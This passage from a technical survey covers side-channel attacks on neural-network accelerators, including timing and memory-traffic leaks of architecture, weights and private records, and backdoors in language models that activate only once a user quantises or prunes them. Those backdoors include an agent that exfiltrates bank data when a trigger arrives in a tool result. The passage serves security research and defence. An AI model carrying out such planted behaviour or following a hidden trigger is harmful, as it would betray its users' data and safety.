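Users' inputs also remain exposed, because the first layer processes them directly and changing its weights does little to hide them. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues reconstructed images from the emissions of an Edge TPU running several different networks. They used a generative neural network, so some of the detail may be plausible guesswork, as with the coloured photographs from the FPGA attack. *Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions* (2025) describes a program that learns to predict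 private attributes of a user's input directly from the traces, so an attacker may not need to reconstruct an image.

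## What pruned models reveal when an accelerator skips zeros

The traffic between an accelerator and its external memory can reveal a network's architecture, as the Edge TPU's emissions do. This is true even if the accelerator encrypts everything it stores there, because an observer can still count the bytes. On a chip that saves memory by leaving out zeros, the number of bytes depends on the values, so the count also reveals some information about the weights and the users' data.

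### What an observer on the memory bus sees

*SparseLock* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2023) sets out the usual assumptions. The processor, the accelerator and their caches share one trusted package. The memory outside it is open to the attacker, who may control the operating system or have a probe on the memory bus. For each transfer, the attacker sees the address, the time, and whether it is a read or a write. The attacker can't decrypt the data or change it unnoticed, but can send the model inputs of their choice.

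These assumptions fit a camera or phone better than a large data-centre GPU. When the memory sits in the same package as the processor, a probe can't reach the connection between them. Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, note that some designs for secure GPUs treat this memory as trusted for that reason. Many other accelerators still use separate memory chips.

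### Layer sizes from reads and writes

In *Reverse engineering convolutional neural networks through side-channel information leaks*, Hua, Zhang and Suh (2018) used this traffic to work out the architecture of dense (unpruned) networks. In *A Survey on Side-Channel-based Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Zuzak and colleagues explain the reasoning. The accelerator never writes to its weights during inference, so addresses it only reads must hold weights. Addresses it writes hold a layer's output, and reading one back marks the start of the next layer. Each array fills one continuous stretch of memory, whose length gives the array's size.

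Suppose the first layer takes a 32 × 32 colour image and every number occupies one byte. The attacker sees the accelerator read 3,072 bytes of image and 432 bytes of weights, then write 16,384 bytes of output. If the layer has K square filters of width R, and each filter produces a P × P output, then

R² × 3 × K = 432

P² × K = 16,384

The first equation allows filter widths of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12. Of these, only 3, 6 and 12 make P a whole number, and widths of 6 and 12 would make the output far wider than the image. The layer must therefore have 16 filters of 3 × 3.

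In real networks, different settings can often produce the same sizes, because a filter may move several positions at a time and a pooling step may shrink the output before the accelerator stores it. Running time is proportional to the number of multiplications, so the attacker can use it to discard some candidates. The attacker then trains the remaining candidates briefly and drops those with poor accuracy. *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (Weerasena and Mishra, 2023) reports that the attack by Hua and colleagues left 24 possible architectures for AlexNet.

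The order of the addresses also gives clues about an accelerator's loops. An accelerator processes a large layer in small tiles using nested loops, and each loop makes the address pattern repeat at its own interval. Shrivastava and Sarangi applied a Fourier transform, which finds repeating intervals in a signal, to the address pattern of VGG-16's first layer and found three peaks, one for each loop. *Bandwidth Utilization Side-Channel on ML Inference Accelerators* (2021) describes an attack that works without addresses. It records only how busy the memory bus is, then uses one program to find the layer boundaries and another to classify each layer's dimensions.

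Weerasena and Mishra narrowed the candidates for AlexNet to the correct architecture by exploiting how dataflow accelerators reuse data. In these chips, neighbouring multiply-add units pass inputs directly to each other. Suppose four units compute four neighbouring outputs. In the first cycle they read inputs 1 to 4. In the second they need inputs 2 to 5, but three of those are already in neighbouring units, so the chip reads only input 5. If the filter moved two positions at a time, the second cycle would need four new inputs. The number of reads therefore helps reveal the filter's step as well as its size.

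The attack also recovered the full architectures of LeNet, VGG-16 and YOLOv2. It targeted generic models of two common dataflow designs rather than a particular commercial chip. The reads that show this reuse come from a buffer inside the accelerator, so a probe on the external bus would miss them. A hardware Trojan could record them, and Weerasena and Mishra mention Trojans as a risk in devices that combine parts from many vendors.

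### What the count of non-zero values reveals

A dense accelerator moves the same number of bytes for every input. A sparse accelerator, one designed to take advantage of zeros, writes only the non-zero values to memory, together with a compact record of their positions. The record can be a mask with one bit for each position. Take these eight values:

0, 0, 5, 0, 3, 0, 0, 7

Suppose an accelerator stores eight one-byte values as a mask that marks which are nonzero, followed by only the nonzero values. If the mask is 00101001, the accelerator stores one byte of mask and three bytes of values, or four bytes instead of eight. Anyone who sees four bytes go to memory can infer that three of the eight values were nonzero. Because ReLU turns every negative sum into zero, they can also infer how many sums in the layer were positive.

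Hua and colleagues used such counts to learn about weights. Consider a unit with one input x, a weight of 0.3 and a bias of −0.6:

output = max(0, 0.3x − 0.6)

The attacker raises x in small steps. The output stays at zero until x passes 2, and then the accelerator has one more value to store. At that point the weighted input exactly cancels the bias:

2 × weight + bias = 0, so bias ÷ weight = −2

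The attacker learns this ratio without seeing the weight or the bias. A weight of 3 with a bias of −6 would give the same result, so the ratio alone doesn't determine their scale.

For a unit with several inputs, the attacker sets all but one to zero and repeats the test. If the second input switches the unit on at 3, its weight is two thirds of the first. A negative weight can't switch this unit on, so the attacker holds the first input at 4, which makes the sum 0.6, and then raises the input with the negative weight until the output falls to zero. If this happens at 6, that weight is −0.1, or one sixth of the bias. By repeating this for each input, the attacker can express every weight as a multiple of the unit's bias, which leaves one unknown number per unit.

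Liu and colleagues say their method greatly reduces the search space for the weights but does not fully recover them. The method works best in the first layer, where the attacker sets the inputs directly. In a convolutional layer, one filter produces outputs at many positions, so the attacker has to design images that activate only a few of those outputs at once.

### HuffDuff: counting outputs at the edge of the image

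Pruning disrupts the equations that reveal layer sizes. If a developer prunes three quarters of the 432 weights in the earlier example, the accelerator stores only 108 of them. The attacker doesn't know how many are missing, so the 108 weights could equally belong to a smaller unpruned layer. The output size doesn't help either, because it now changes with every image.

*HuffDuff* (Yang, Nair and Lis, 2023) showed how to recover filter sizes anyway. The attack sends the network images with one non-zero pixel and moves that pixel across the image. A filter gives a non-zero output only where one of its non-zero weights falls on that pixel. When the pixel is in the middle of the image, every weight falls on it for one of the outputs. When it is near the edge, some of those outputs would lie outside the image, so there are fewer non-zero outputs.

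The table shows this for a one-dimensional image, with the bright pixel at different distances from the left edge. It applies when the output is as long as the image, the bias is zero and all the remaining weights are positive.

| Filter | Pixel at position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width 3, unpruned | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Width 5, second and fourth weights pruned | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
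| Width 5, unpruned | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The narrow filter and the pruned wide filter each have three non-zero weights, so an attacker who looks only at the number of stored weights can't tell them apart. But the count levels off at position 2 for a filter of width 3 and at position 3 for both filters of width 5. In general, a filter of width 2k + 1 reaches its full count at position k + 1.

Pruning could make one filter look narrower by removing its outermost weights, but a layer typically has many filters of the same width, and the attacker can use their combined count. The true width stays hidden only if pruning removes the outer weights from every filter.

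Shrivastava and Sarangi repeated the attack while designing a defence against it. They used inputs of 32 values and filters of width 3, 5 and 7 with different amounts of pruning, and found patterns that reliably identified the filter size. In a five-layer version of LeNet, the edge effect was strongest in the first layer and weakened in later layers, which still leaked some information.

The counts in later layers are also harder to interpret, because each layer spreads the bright pixel's influence further. Two layers of width 3 affect the same range of positions as one layer of width 5, so an attacker has to identify the first layer before the second.

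HuffDuff mainly recovers filter sizes. To copy the network, an attacker would still need the number of filters, the connections between layers, and either the weights or enough training data to learn new ones. The attacker must also feed the network these artificial images, which may be difficult in a product that takes its input only from a built-in camera.

### Private records from response times

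Skipping zeros saves time as well as memory, so an attacker may be able to use timing instead of memory traffic. *SparseLeakyNets* (Maji, Lee and Chandrakasan, 2024) used timing to predict how a sparse embedded network had classified an input. *THOR* (Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) described an attack based on value-dependent timing in Intel's AMX unit.

*FEATUREBLEED* (Asher, Dizani and colleagues, 2026) extended this to information that users never send. Many online services receive only an identifier, such as a patient number, and look up private details to feed into the model. The service returns the model's decision without those details, but they still affect how many activations are zero, and therefore how long the reply takes. In one test, the hospital records of patients who had had one type of operation produced 4% more zeros than the records of patients who had had another,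 and the model finished sooner.

The attacker is an ordinary customer who times their own requests. They collect response times for identifiers whose private details they know, then train a classifier to predict the same details for other people. The researchers tested the attack on Intel processors, with and without AMX, and on an NVIDIA A100 GPU. The table shows how often the classifier was right about patients in the hospital dataset.

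| Private detail | Intel, standard vector instructions (AVX) | Intel AMX | NVIDIA A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical procedure (ten types) | 61.0% | 61.1% | 70.3% |
| Sex | 58.2% | 61.6% | 66.3% |
| Ethnicity | 74.6% | 74.9% | 80.1% |
| Race | 23.2% | 20.9% | 43.6% |
| Source of admission | 41.4% | 43.8% | 50.9% |

Accuracy ranged from 24% for operations on blood vessels to 99% for caesarean sections, compared with 10% for random guessing among the ten procedures. The paper's headline figure, an advantage of 98.87 percentage points for caesareans, uses a rescaled measure in which guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 100. The plain difference from guessing is 89 points.

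Timing may not account for all of that difference. The classifier also used the model's answer and the patient's non-sensitive details, and some of these could narrow down the procedure by themselves. The paper compares the attack with random guessing but not with the same classifier given no response times, so it is unclear how much the leak contributed.

A separate test isolates the timing better. It seems to have been a choice between two options, since accuracy was 50% for the smallest network. Among four-layer networks, accuracy rose to 63% with 128 units per layer and 99% with 512, although it was slightly lower with 256 than with 128. Larger models may therefore leak more. The time differences were typically 20,000 to 30,000 processor cycles, or about 7 to 10 microseconds at 3 GHz. An attacker on the internet would probably have to repeat each request many times to distinguish such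 a small difference from network delays.

Intel and NVIDIA confirmed the findings but said they couldn't guarantee privacy against such attacks, because the optimisation gets its speed from the same timing differences. They recommended defences in software. Asher and colleagues estimate that switching off zero-skipping in AMX would use 25% more energy per operation and double the running time. They propose holding every reply until the longest possible processing time has passed. On the hospital data, this delay made replies 7.24% slower on average across the three types of hardware and required no extra computation. The delay doesn't hide anything from an attacker who can watch the memory bus.

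### Whether pruning helps or hurts secrecy

Pruning protects a model's architecture from an attacker who can only watch memory traffic, because the volume of stored data no longer matches the layer sizes. It gives much less protection once the attacker can choose the inputs, as HuffDuff shows. A chip that exploits zeros is also less secure for weights and private data than a dense one, because a dense chip moves the same number of bytes for every input, so an attacker can't learn about either from the byte count.

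Most of this harm comes from zeros in the activations, which ReLU produces even in an unpruned model. A chip could store pruned weights compactly and still write every layer's output in full. The attacker would then see a fixed number of bytes, so neither HuffDuff nor the search for weight ratios would have a changing count to measure. The design would lose the memory savings on activations, and it would also have to process their zeros to keep the running time constant.

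Some researchers have tried to use pruning as a defence against power and electromagnetic attacks. *MACPruning* (2025) proposes dropping a random set of input pixels on each run and skipping the operations that depend on them. An attacker who averages many recordings can no longer rely on the same operation happening at the same moment in each one. This kind of defence works only if the network can still give good answers from an approximate calculation. Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues broke this kind of defence in *Double Strike* (2026).

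Pruned storage can also help an attacker damage a model. Lee and colleagues describe an attack that flips bits in the stored positions of the weights, so that a weight keeps its value but is connected to the wrong input. After 30 flips, an object detector detected a chair in an image of a person and a horse. The attacker needed full knowledge of the model, including its storage format.

### Hiding the memory traffic

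Encrypting the weights doesn't stop HuffDuff, because encryption doesn't change how many outputs are zero. Oblivious RAM, a general-purpose defence, provably hides which addresses a program uses, but according to Lee and colleagues it greatly increases memory delays and the bandwidth a program needs. Accelerator designers have therefore tried methods with less overhead, such as shuffling the order of accesses, adding dummy reads and writes, and splitting layers so that the attacker miscounts them.

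Shrivastava and Sarangi (2024), in *NeuroPlug*, report that they broke six of these cheaper defences. They combined three techniques:

- **Averaging.** Suppose a layer writes 10,000 bytes and the defence adds a random number of dummy bytes, 2,000 on average. After many runs, the attacker's average settles at 12,000.
- **Leaked constants.** If the chip's designers fixed the figure of 2,000 in hardware, an insider can reveal it, and the attacker subtracts it.
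- **Knowledge of other networks.** Layer sizes in published networks tend to follow a few patterns, which rules out many candidates. Dummy data can also give itself away, for example if the chip keeps rewriting an address without changing its content.

Breaking a defence took at most 60,000 runs of the model. The researchers had no manufactured chips to attack, but they estimate that breaking a defence on one would take eight to ten hours.

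If encryption always turns the same value at the same address into the same encrypted result, an attacker can tell when the content has not changed. In *HyperTheft*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024) used patterns in encrypted data to recover weights from networks running in a trusted execution environment, an area of memory that the processor keeps encrypted. Hiding only the volume of traffic would not prevent this.

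SparseLock hides the volume by packing data into fixed-size bins. The accelerator compresses each tile, encrypts it and groups several tiles in one bin, which it always transfers whole. If a bin holds 128 bytes, three tiles of 40, 60 and 25 bytes nearly fill it, and so do two tiles of 90 and 35. The attacker sees one 128-byte transfer in both cases and can't tell how many tiles it contains or how well each one compressed.

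NeuroPlug also uses compression and bins, but arranges all the network's computations in one long sequence so that tiles don't have to follow the layers' boundaries. If X is the true volume, the attacker observes

C × X + N

where N is added noise and C is a compression factor that varies with the data. Averaging can remove N, but the attacker still doesn't know C. In the first few layers, an attacker who chose the input might be able to estimate C, so NeuroPlug mixes random data into those layers. The settings for the noise are part of the model's encryption key, which the owner can change if someone leaks it. Shrivastava and Sarangi calculate that the unknown factor leaves an attacker with about 10⁷⁰ times as many possibilities to search.

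Both designs gain speed from better compression, which reduces traffic. Compared with DNNCloak, an earlier protected accelerator, SparseLock ran about 47% faster and NeuroPlug 15% faster. Those comparisons don't show how much slower either design would be than an unprotected sparse chip, which also benefits from compression. Statistical tests and estimates of the search space support the security of both designs, but they give weaker assurance than the guarantee of Oblivious RAM.

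## GATEBLEED: timing leaks from power gating and early exits

Zero-skipping leaks information because a chip's running time depends on the values it processes. With power gating, running time also depends on how recently a program used the circuit. Kalyanapu and colleagues exploited this in an attack they named GATEBLEED, in which a program times the matrix unit in an Intel server processor to learn whether another program on the same core has just used it. If the other program is a neural network with early exits, the timing can reveal whether a particular record was in the network's training data.

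### Five wake-up delays

Intel's AMX unit has eight small storage areas of 1 KB each, called tiles. A program loads matrices into the tiles, and a single instruction multiplies them. The researchers ran one multiplication on a Xeon Gold 5420+, waited, ran another and timed it. As they lengthened the wait, the time for the second multiplication rose in steps:

| State of the unit | Cycles for one multiplication | Microseconds |
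|---|---|---|
| Warm | 50 | 0.025 |
| Cold 1 | 600 | 0.3 |
| Cold 2 | 6,000 | 3 |
| Cold 3 | 9,000 | 4.5 |
| Cold 4 | 20,000 | 10 |

(The last column assumes two billion cycles per second, the rate of the processor's timer.)

Intel had not documented these states. The processor's power draw fell as the unit entered colder states, from 142.08 watts when it was warm to 138.49 watts in the coldest, which is consistent with the chip switching off the unit in stages. The states remained when the researchers fixed the clock speed, changed the numbers in the matrices or turned off the processor's ordinary sleep modes, so none of these caused them.

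The delays are unusually large for a side channel. Intel's older AVX-512 vector unit also powers down when idle, but waking it takes only about 150 extra cycles.

### Why the leak needs a second optimisation

A network without early exits leaves the matrix unit in much the same state for every input, so an attacker who times the unit learns little except that the network ran. Early exits make the unit's state depend on the network's confidence.

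Early exit leaks through response times even without power gating. The usual defence is padding, where the server runs dummy instructions after an early exit so that every reply takes equally long. But ordinary dummy instructions don't use the matrix unit, so it powers down while they run.

Suppose a network has 24 layers that take one millisecond each and can exit after the twelfth. With padding, every reply takes 24 milliseconds. But after an early exit, the matrix unit has been idle for the last 12 of them, so the next program to use it will find it cold, whereas a full pass leaves it warm.

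A mixture of experts can leak in the same way if its experts need different amounts of matrix work. Kalyanapu and colleagues found more than a dozen places in popular software libraries where a private decision determines whether the unit runs. One is the key-value cache. Reusing a stored prompt skips matrix work, so the unit's state might reveal the reuse, as response times do. In a 2026 article, the group cautions that an attack needs such code, but finding it doesn't prove that an attack would work.

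### From a training record to a cold circuit

Suppose a hospital offers a diagnostic model, and an attacker who has someone's scan wants to know whether the hospital trained the model on it. A positive answer might expose a patient's illness or show that the hospital used the scan without permission. The attack has five steps:

1. The attacker submits the scan as an ordinary query. The service may return only a diagnosis and hide the model's confidence.
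2. The network reaches its early exit and calculates its confidence. Models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on, so a training scan might score 0.97 and an unfamiliar one 0.80.
3. With a threshold of 0.9, the training scan exits and the unfamiliar one continues through the remaining layers.
4. After the early exit, the server runs its padding and the matrix unit cools.
5. The attacker's own program, running on the same core, repeatedly times a single matrix multiplication. A fast result means that the model has just used the unit. Several slow results suggest an early exit, and therefore a training scan.

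An attacker who detects every exit correctly will still make some mistakes about which scans were in the training data. A clear, typical scan may exit early even if the model wasn't trained on it, and a difficult training scan may go through every layer.

### Exits, members and experts

The main membership test used a language model with 24 layers and an exit after the twelfth. Kalyanapu and colleagues trained it on 784 English sentences and kept another 300 for testing. They detected its exits with 100% accuracy, but correctly guessed whether a sentence was in the training set only 81% of the time. They identified 78% of the training sentences and wrongly flagged 16% of the others.

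The attack's reported precision is 0.89, meaning that 89% of the sentences it flagged were training sentences. Precision depends on the share of candidates that are training data. With the same error rates, a set of 10,000 records that included 100 training records would yield 78 correct flags and 1,584 false ones, a precision of about 5%. The attack is therefore more useful for checking a record that someone already suspects was used in training than for searching a large collection.

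This small model could easily memorise 784 sentences, which would widen the confidence gap between training sentences and new ones. The group's 2026 article calls it a billion-parameter model, but the published dimensions imply only about nine million weights in its layers. The article also describes the membership result as an upper bound for the set-up.

The image test used a six-layer digit recogniser with an exit after the second layer. Both paths took essentially the same time, so an attacker could not tell them apart by response time. The attack still distinguished early exits from full passes with 99.72% accuracy over 20,000 trials. It worked better when the exit saved more work. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 1.0 when the exit skipped four layers and 0.85 when it skipped two.

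GATEBLEED also reports 99% for membership inference on the digit recogniser. This is less convincing than the exit result, because such networks are usually about as confident on new digits as on the ones they were trained on, and the paper's results table does not list the figure separately.

GATEBLEED tested expert routing on a model with two experts of the same width, one with 24 layers and the other with between 10 and 22. The table shows how well the attack could identify which expert had handled a query.

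| Difference in depth | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers or more | 100% | 1.00 |
| 6 layers | 96% | 0.97 |
| 4 layers | 82% | 0.88 |
| 3 layers | 69% | 0.71 |
| 2 layers | 46% | 0.45 |

The 0.89 precision is for the membership test, as Kalyanapu and colleagues state on their project page, although the paper's abstract mentions it alongside the expert result.

When the experts' depths differed by two layers, the attack did no better than guessing. This matters because the experts in widely used models such as Mixtral are all the same size, so the matrix unit does about the same amount of work whichever ones the router picks. The researchers say they patterned their model on Mixtral, but they added the unequal depths that made the attack work. Their result applies better to newer designs that use experts of different sizes or vary the number of experts per token.

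### How realistic is a shared core?

The attacker needs no special privileges, but must be able to send queries to the model and run a program on the same processor core. The operating system then alternates between the attacker's program and the one running the model. In the 2026 article's threat model, nobody else uses the system during the attack.

These conditions are hard to meet on a commercial service. Many cloud virtual machines reserve whole cores for one customer, so other customers' programs can't run on them. A busy model server also processes other people's requests, which would warm the unit between the attacker's query and the measurement. In NC State's *Hardware Vulnerability Allows Attackers to Hack AI Training Data* (2025), one of the researchers calls the work a "proof-of-concept finding".

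The target must also use early exits, which are harder to apply to language models than to image classifiers. Yoo (2026) explains in *ADEPT* that skipping layers leaves out key-value cache entries that later tokens need, which limits the savings. Large language models also mostly run on GPUs. Kalyanapu and colleagues report preliminary signs of similar power gating on NVIDIA's A100, but do not report an attack on a model there.

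An attacker who can't share a core might time whole replies over a network. In the language-model test, reply times for training sentences and new sentences differed by about 500,000 cycles, or a quarter of a millisecond. Most of that difference probably comes from the layers the early exit skipped, in which case padding would hide it.

Sharing a core is most plausible when the attacker runs the server. Confidential computing is meant to protect a customer's program from the cloud operator by encrypting its memory, but the operator still decides which programs run on which core. Kalyanapu and colleagues measured the same wake-up delays inside an SGX enclave, one of Intel's protected areas. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues write in *TDXRay* that most confidential-computing deployments exclude side channels of this kind from the threats they cover, so application developers have to deal with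 them.

### Fixes and their costs

The researchers disclosed the problem to Intel between May 2023 and May 2024, and Intel confirmed it. When the paper came out, one of the researchers was at Intel Labs, which also helped fund the research. In June 2024 Lenovo released a firmware update for the affected server and rated the update critical.

According to Kalyanapu and colleagues, the update and version 9.5 of Red Hat's Linux both remove only the two coldest states. The remaining delays reach about 6,000 cycles, 120 times the warm figure, so the attacks on AI models still work. The update does stop a related attack, which combined the wake-up delay with the processor flaw Spectre to read a server's memory over a network at one bit every 15 seconds.

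A complete fix has to stop the unit's state from depending on the previous program's activity. The researchers measured the overhead of keeping the unit in one state permanently, and of switching it off at every context switch, when the operating system replaces one program on a core with another.

| Fix | Extra power | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| Always warm | 12% | None |
| Always in cold state 1 | 8.1% | 2.5% |
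| Always in cold state 2 | 5% | 11.1% |
| Always in the coldest state | None | 35% |
| Off at each context switch, fewer than 10 per second | Under 2% | Under 2% |
| Off at each context switch, about 1,000 per second | 11.6% | 30% |

Kalyanapu and colleagues consider switching the unit off at context switches the most practical fix, though it increases power use by 2% to 12%. The unit is then always cold when the attacker's program starts running, whatever the model did before. On a server that switches programs often, the longer running time is a bigger drawback than the extra power. The fix also requires a change to the operating system or firmware, so a model's developer can't apply it alone.

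Developers can instead change what the model does. They could replace ordinary padding with real matrix multiplications, which would keep the unit warm but use the energy that early exit was meant to save. For a mixture-of-experts model that normally uses 2 of 16 experts, running all 16 every time would hide which two the model chose but take up to eight times as long.

Hiding or rounding the model's confidence scores doesn't help, because the attack doesn't use them. GATEBLEED argues that differentially private training, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any single record, doesn't help either, because the attack bypasses the model's output. This argument is doubtful. The noise limits what the weights can reveal about a record, and the exit decision depends on the weights, so the noise should also limit what an attacker can learn from exits. Differentially private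 training usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

### Other ways to observe exits and experts

Attackers don't always need to share a core to see where an input exits. In *Weaponizing the Exit*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) identified the exit from response times with over 99% accuracy. They also describe earlier work in which the exit revealed the model's predicted class.

One attack makes early exits reveal something unrelated to the model's task. The attacker is a cloud provider that supplies the model but can't see customers' inputs or the model's answers. For example, before deployment the provider trains an age-estimation model to be confident at one exit when a photograph shows a white man, and less confident there for everyone else. It also trains the earlier exits to be unsure about white men, so that their photographs don't exit before that point. The provider can then guess from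 the response time alone whether a photograph shows a white man.

On average across ten target properties and four image datasets, 79% of the inputs the attack flagged had the target property, and the attack found 71% of all inputs with that property. The best alternative method averaged 23% and 52%. The models' accuracy at their official task fell by less than 1.3%, so a customer would have little reason to suspect anything. Padding would hide the exits from a provider that measures only response times.

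Expert choices can reveal much more than early exits if the attacker sees them in detail. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a model to reconstruct text from the experts chosen for each token. It recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages. Adding noise to the choices made reconstruction less accurate but didn't prevent it. GATEBLEED reveals far less, because it shows only which of two experts handled a whole query.

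*MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs only the number of tokens each expert processed. The attacker trains a classifier on these counts to predict which of 116 common illnesses a health question mentions.

### Inputs that prevent early exits

An attacker can also use early exits to waste a server's computing power. *A Panda? No, It's a Sloth* (2020) introduced DeepSloth, which makes imperceptible changes to an image so that no intermediate classifier becomes confident enough to trigger an early exit. According to *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), DeepSloth removed 90% to 100% of the savings from early exit. In a system that ran the first layers on a small device and the rest in the cloud, it raised the average delay for small images from 0.5 to about 11 milliseconds. The attack can't make the network run more layers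 than it has, so an operator with enough hardware for full passes loses the savings but can keep the service running.

Newer attacks target expert routing and work even when all the experts are the same size. Operators often spread the experts over several chips. RepetitionCurse, covered in the survey by Gu and colleagues, uses repetitive prompts to send every token to the same few experts, which overloads their chips while the others sit idle. On Mixtral, this made replies take about three times as long. Misrouter, published in 2026, slowed models two- to fourfold using only ordinary queries.

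Defences against these slowdowns are still weak. Filtering images before they reach the network restored early exits for at least 85% of inputs under DeepSloth, but that attacker did not try to evade the filter. In a similar system, where a device sends low-confidence images to the cloud, attackers who adapted to the filtering defeated all twelve methods tested. Training on altered text worked better for a 12-layer language model. Under attack, its average exit moved from layer 11.5 back to about layer 6, roughly where it had been on normal text, but its accuracy on normal text fell by 8 to 18 percentage points.

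## Model files that turn malicious when quantised or pruned

A supplier can publish a full-precision model that behaves well in tests but behaves maliciously, for example by writing insecure code, once the user quantises or prunes it. As with the cloud provider that trained early exits to reveal private details, the supplier plants the behaviour before the user receives the model. The attack needs no hardware fault, no access to the user's machine and, in most versions, no special input.

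Users compress models mainly to save memory. In a 4-bit format, a model with eight billion parameters takes about 4 GB, which fits on an ordinary graphics card. Anyone can upload a model to a public site such as Hugging Face. A careful user might download one, test it on a rented server, find it harmless and then quantise it for a laptop, which would run a quantised version that nobody has tested.

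### Room to hide inside a rounding step

If a quantised format stores values 0.1 apart, every weight from 0.25 to 0.35 rounds to 0.3. An attacker can move a weight anywhere in that range and change the full-precision model without changing the quantised one.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, applied this idea to language models, after earlier work on image classifiers. Their attacker first trains a model to misbehave and works out the range within which each weight rounds to the same stored value. The attacker then trains the model again on good examples. Whenever a weight leaves its range, the program moves it back to the nearest edge. Here is the process for three weights:

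| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After malicious training | 0.33 | 0.52 | −0.18 | 0.67 |
| Allowed range | 0.25 to 0.35 | 0.45 to 0.55 | −0.25 to −0.15 | |
| After retraining (published) | 0.26 | 0.46 | −0.24 | 0.48 |
| After the user quantises it | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.6 |

Suppose all three inputs are 1 and the model misbehaves when the sum exceeds 0.55. The sum is 0.48 in the published model, but quantisation raises it to 0.6, which triggers the misbehaviour. A real layer sums thousands of such products, so small shifts can add up to a large change.

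The simplest formats in use set the step size from the largest weight in each block, so the attacker leaves that weight unchanged. To attack several formats at once, the attacker keeps every other weight within the range the formats share. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result that models with the same quantised form can behave differently. A test of the full-precision model therefore can't certify the quantised one.

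The 2024 experiments used real quantisation software. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, originally wrote code without the tested vulnerabilities 78.2% of the time. After the attack, the full-precision version did so 98.0% of the time, so it might even attract users who care about security. The 8-bit version did so only 18.5% of the time. An attacked version of Google's Gemma-2b mentioned McDonald's in 0.13% of its answers at full precision and 74.7% in a 4-bit format. Retraining the smallest model within the ranges took only 84 minutes, compared with 66 minutes for ordinary retraining.

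### GGUF files and more complex quantisers

Many people run language models on their own computers with llama.cpp or Ollama, two programs that use a file format called GGUF. Its most popular quantisation methods, the k-quants, try several step sizes for each small group of weights and keep the one with the lowest overall rounding error, rather than taking the step size directly from the largest weight. Moving one weight can therefore change how its neighbours round, so the attacker can't calculate exact ranges.

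In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) found that approximate ranges are enough to preserve the planted behaviour, even though some stored values still change. They let each weight move only between its trained value and its rounded value, so a weight of 0.33 that rounds to 0.3 could move between 0.30 and 0.33. They also froze the weights that most influenced the step sizes.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers built a separate malicious model for each behaviour and designed each one to work in nine GGUF formats, using slightly wider ranges.

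| Version | Code without tested vulnerabilities | Harmless requests refused | Answers mentioning McDonald's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, full precision | 71.5% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Attacked, full precision | 100.0% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Attacked, 2-bit (Q2_K) | 23.1% | 26.6% | 25.1% |
| Attacked, 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 36.1% | 23.4% | 77.1% |
| Attacked, 6-bit (Q6_K) | 30.8% | 23.5% | 55.9% |

Formats with more bits have smaller steps, which leave the attacker less room to adjust the weights, but the attack still worked at six bits. It could also remove a chat model's safety training. Four small chat models complied with at most 14.7% of harmful requests at full precision, and with 75% to 93.7% in a 4-bit format.

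Other quantisers seemed safer for a time. GPTQ compensates for rounding errors by using sample text, called calibration data, to adjust the weights it has not yet rounded. How a weight rounds therefore depends on the weights rounded before it. The *Mind the Gap* attack worked only partly on GPTQ. It made a small model write insecure code but produced almost no advertising.

*Widening the Gap* (2026) removed much of this protection with a different method. Suppose a 4-bit format has seven steps on each side of zero. If the largest weight in a block is 0.7, the step is 0.1 and a weight of 0.3 is preserved. If the attacker raises the largest weight to 14, the step becomes 2, and every weight between −1 and 1 rounds to zero. An attacker can plant such outliers to choose which other weights quantisation will set to zero. The paper reports high success rates on GPTQ and AWQ, which both use calibration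 data, and on the GGUF formats that use it.

### Agents and translators

A software agent's output can take effect immediately, before a person has a chance to notice anything strange. In *AGENTQ*, Liu and Yan (2026) attacked models that call external tools, for example to send data or make payments. Their backdoor activates only when the model has been quantised and its input contains a trigger phrase. At full precision, none of their six models misbehaved on any triggered test input. After quantisation in whichever of three formats worked best, the attacks succeeded 76% to 100% of the time.

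The trigger can also come from data that a tool returns to the agent, rather than from the user. When Liu and Yan hid it there, the attack worked in all 30 attempts on a quantised model and in none of 30 at full precision. In a simulated banking task, the quantised agent copied private account data into an outgoing payment.

Dardini and colleagues attacked two translation models to make them confuse friend and foe when translating military messages from English into Ukrainian. They measured no such errors at 16-bit precision, but after quantisation the models translated "enemy" as "ally", or the reverse, in up to 85.02% of the tested cases. The messages were synthetic and followed templates, which may have made the swap easier to learn than with real communications.

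### Hiding behaviour in the weights that survive pruning

An attacker can also hide the correction in weights that the user will delete when pruning the model. Deleting them brings back the misbehaviour they suppressed, much as rounding in the quantisation attack undoes the retraining that made the model look harmless.

Suppose the planted behaviour adds 2 to a sum inside the network, and some small weights elsewhere subtract 2, so the effects cancel in the published model. If pruning removes the small weights, the planted behaviour takes effect. The attacker therefore has to predict which weights a user will remove.

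Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, showed that this is possible for the three pruning methods supported by vLLM, the serving program described earlier:

- **Magnitude pruning** removes the weights closest to zero.
- **Wanda** multiplies each weight's size by the typical size of its input and removes the weights with the lowest scores. A weight of 0.5 with a typical input of 0.1 scores 0.05, so Wanda would remove it before a weight of 0.2 with an input of 1, which scores 0.2.
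- **SparseGPT** uses a related score, but also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for those it removes.

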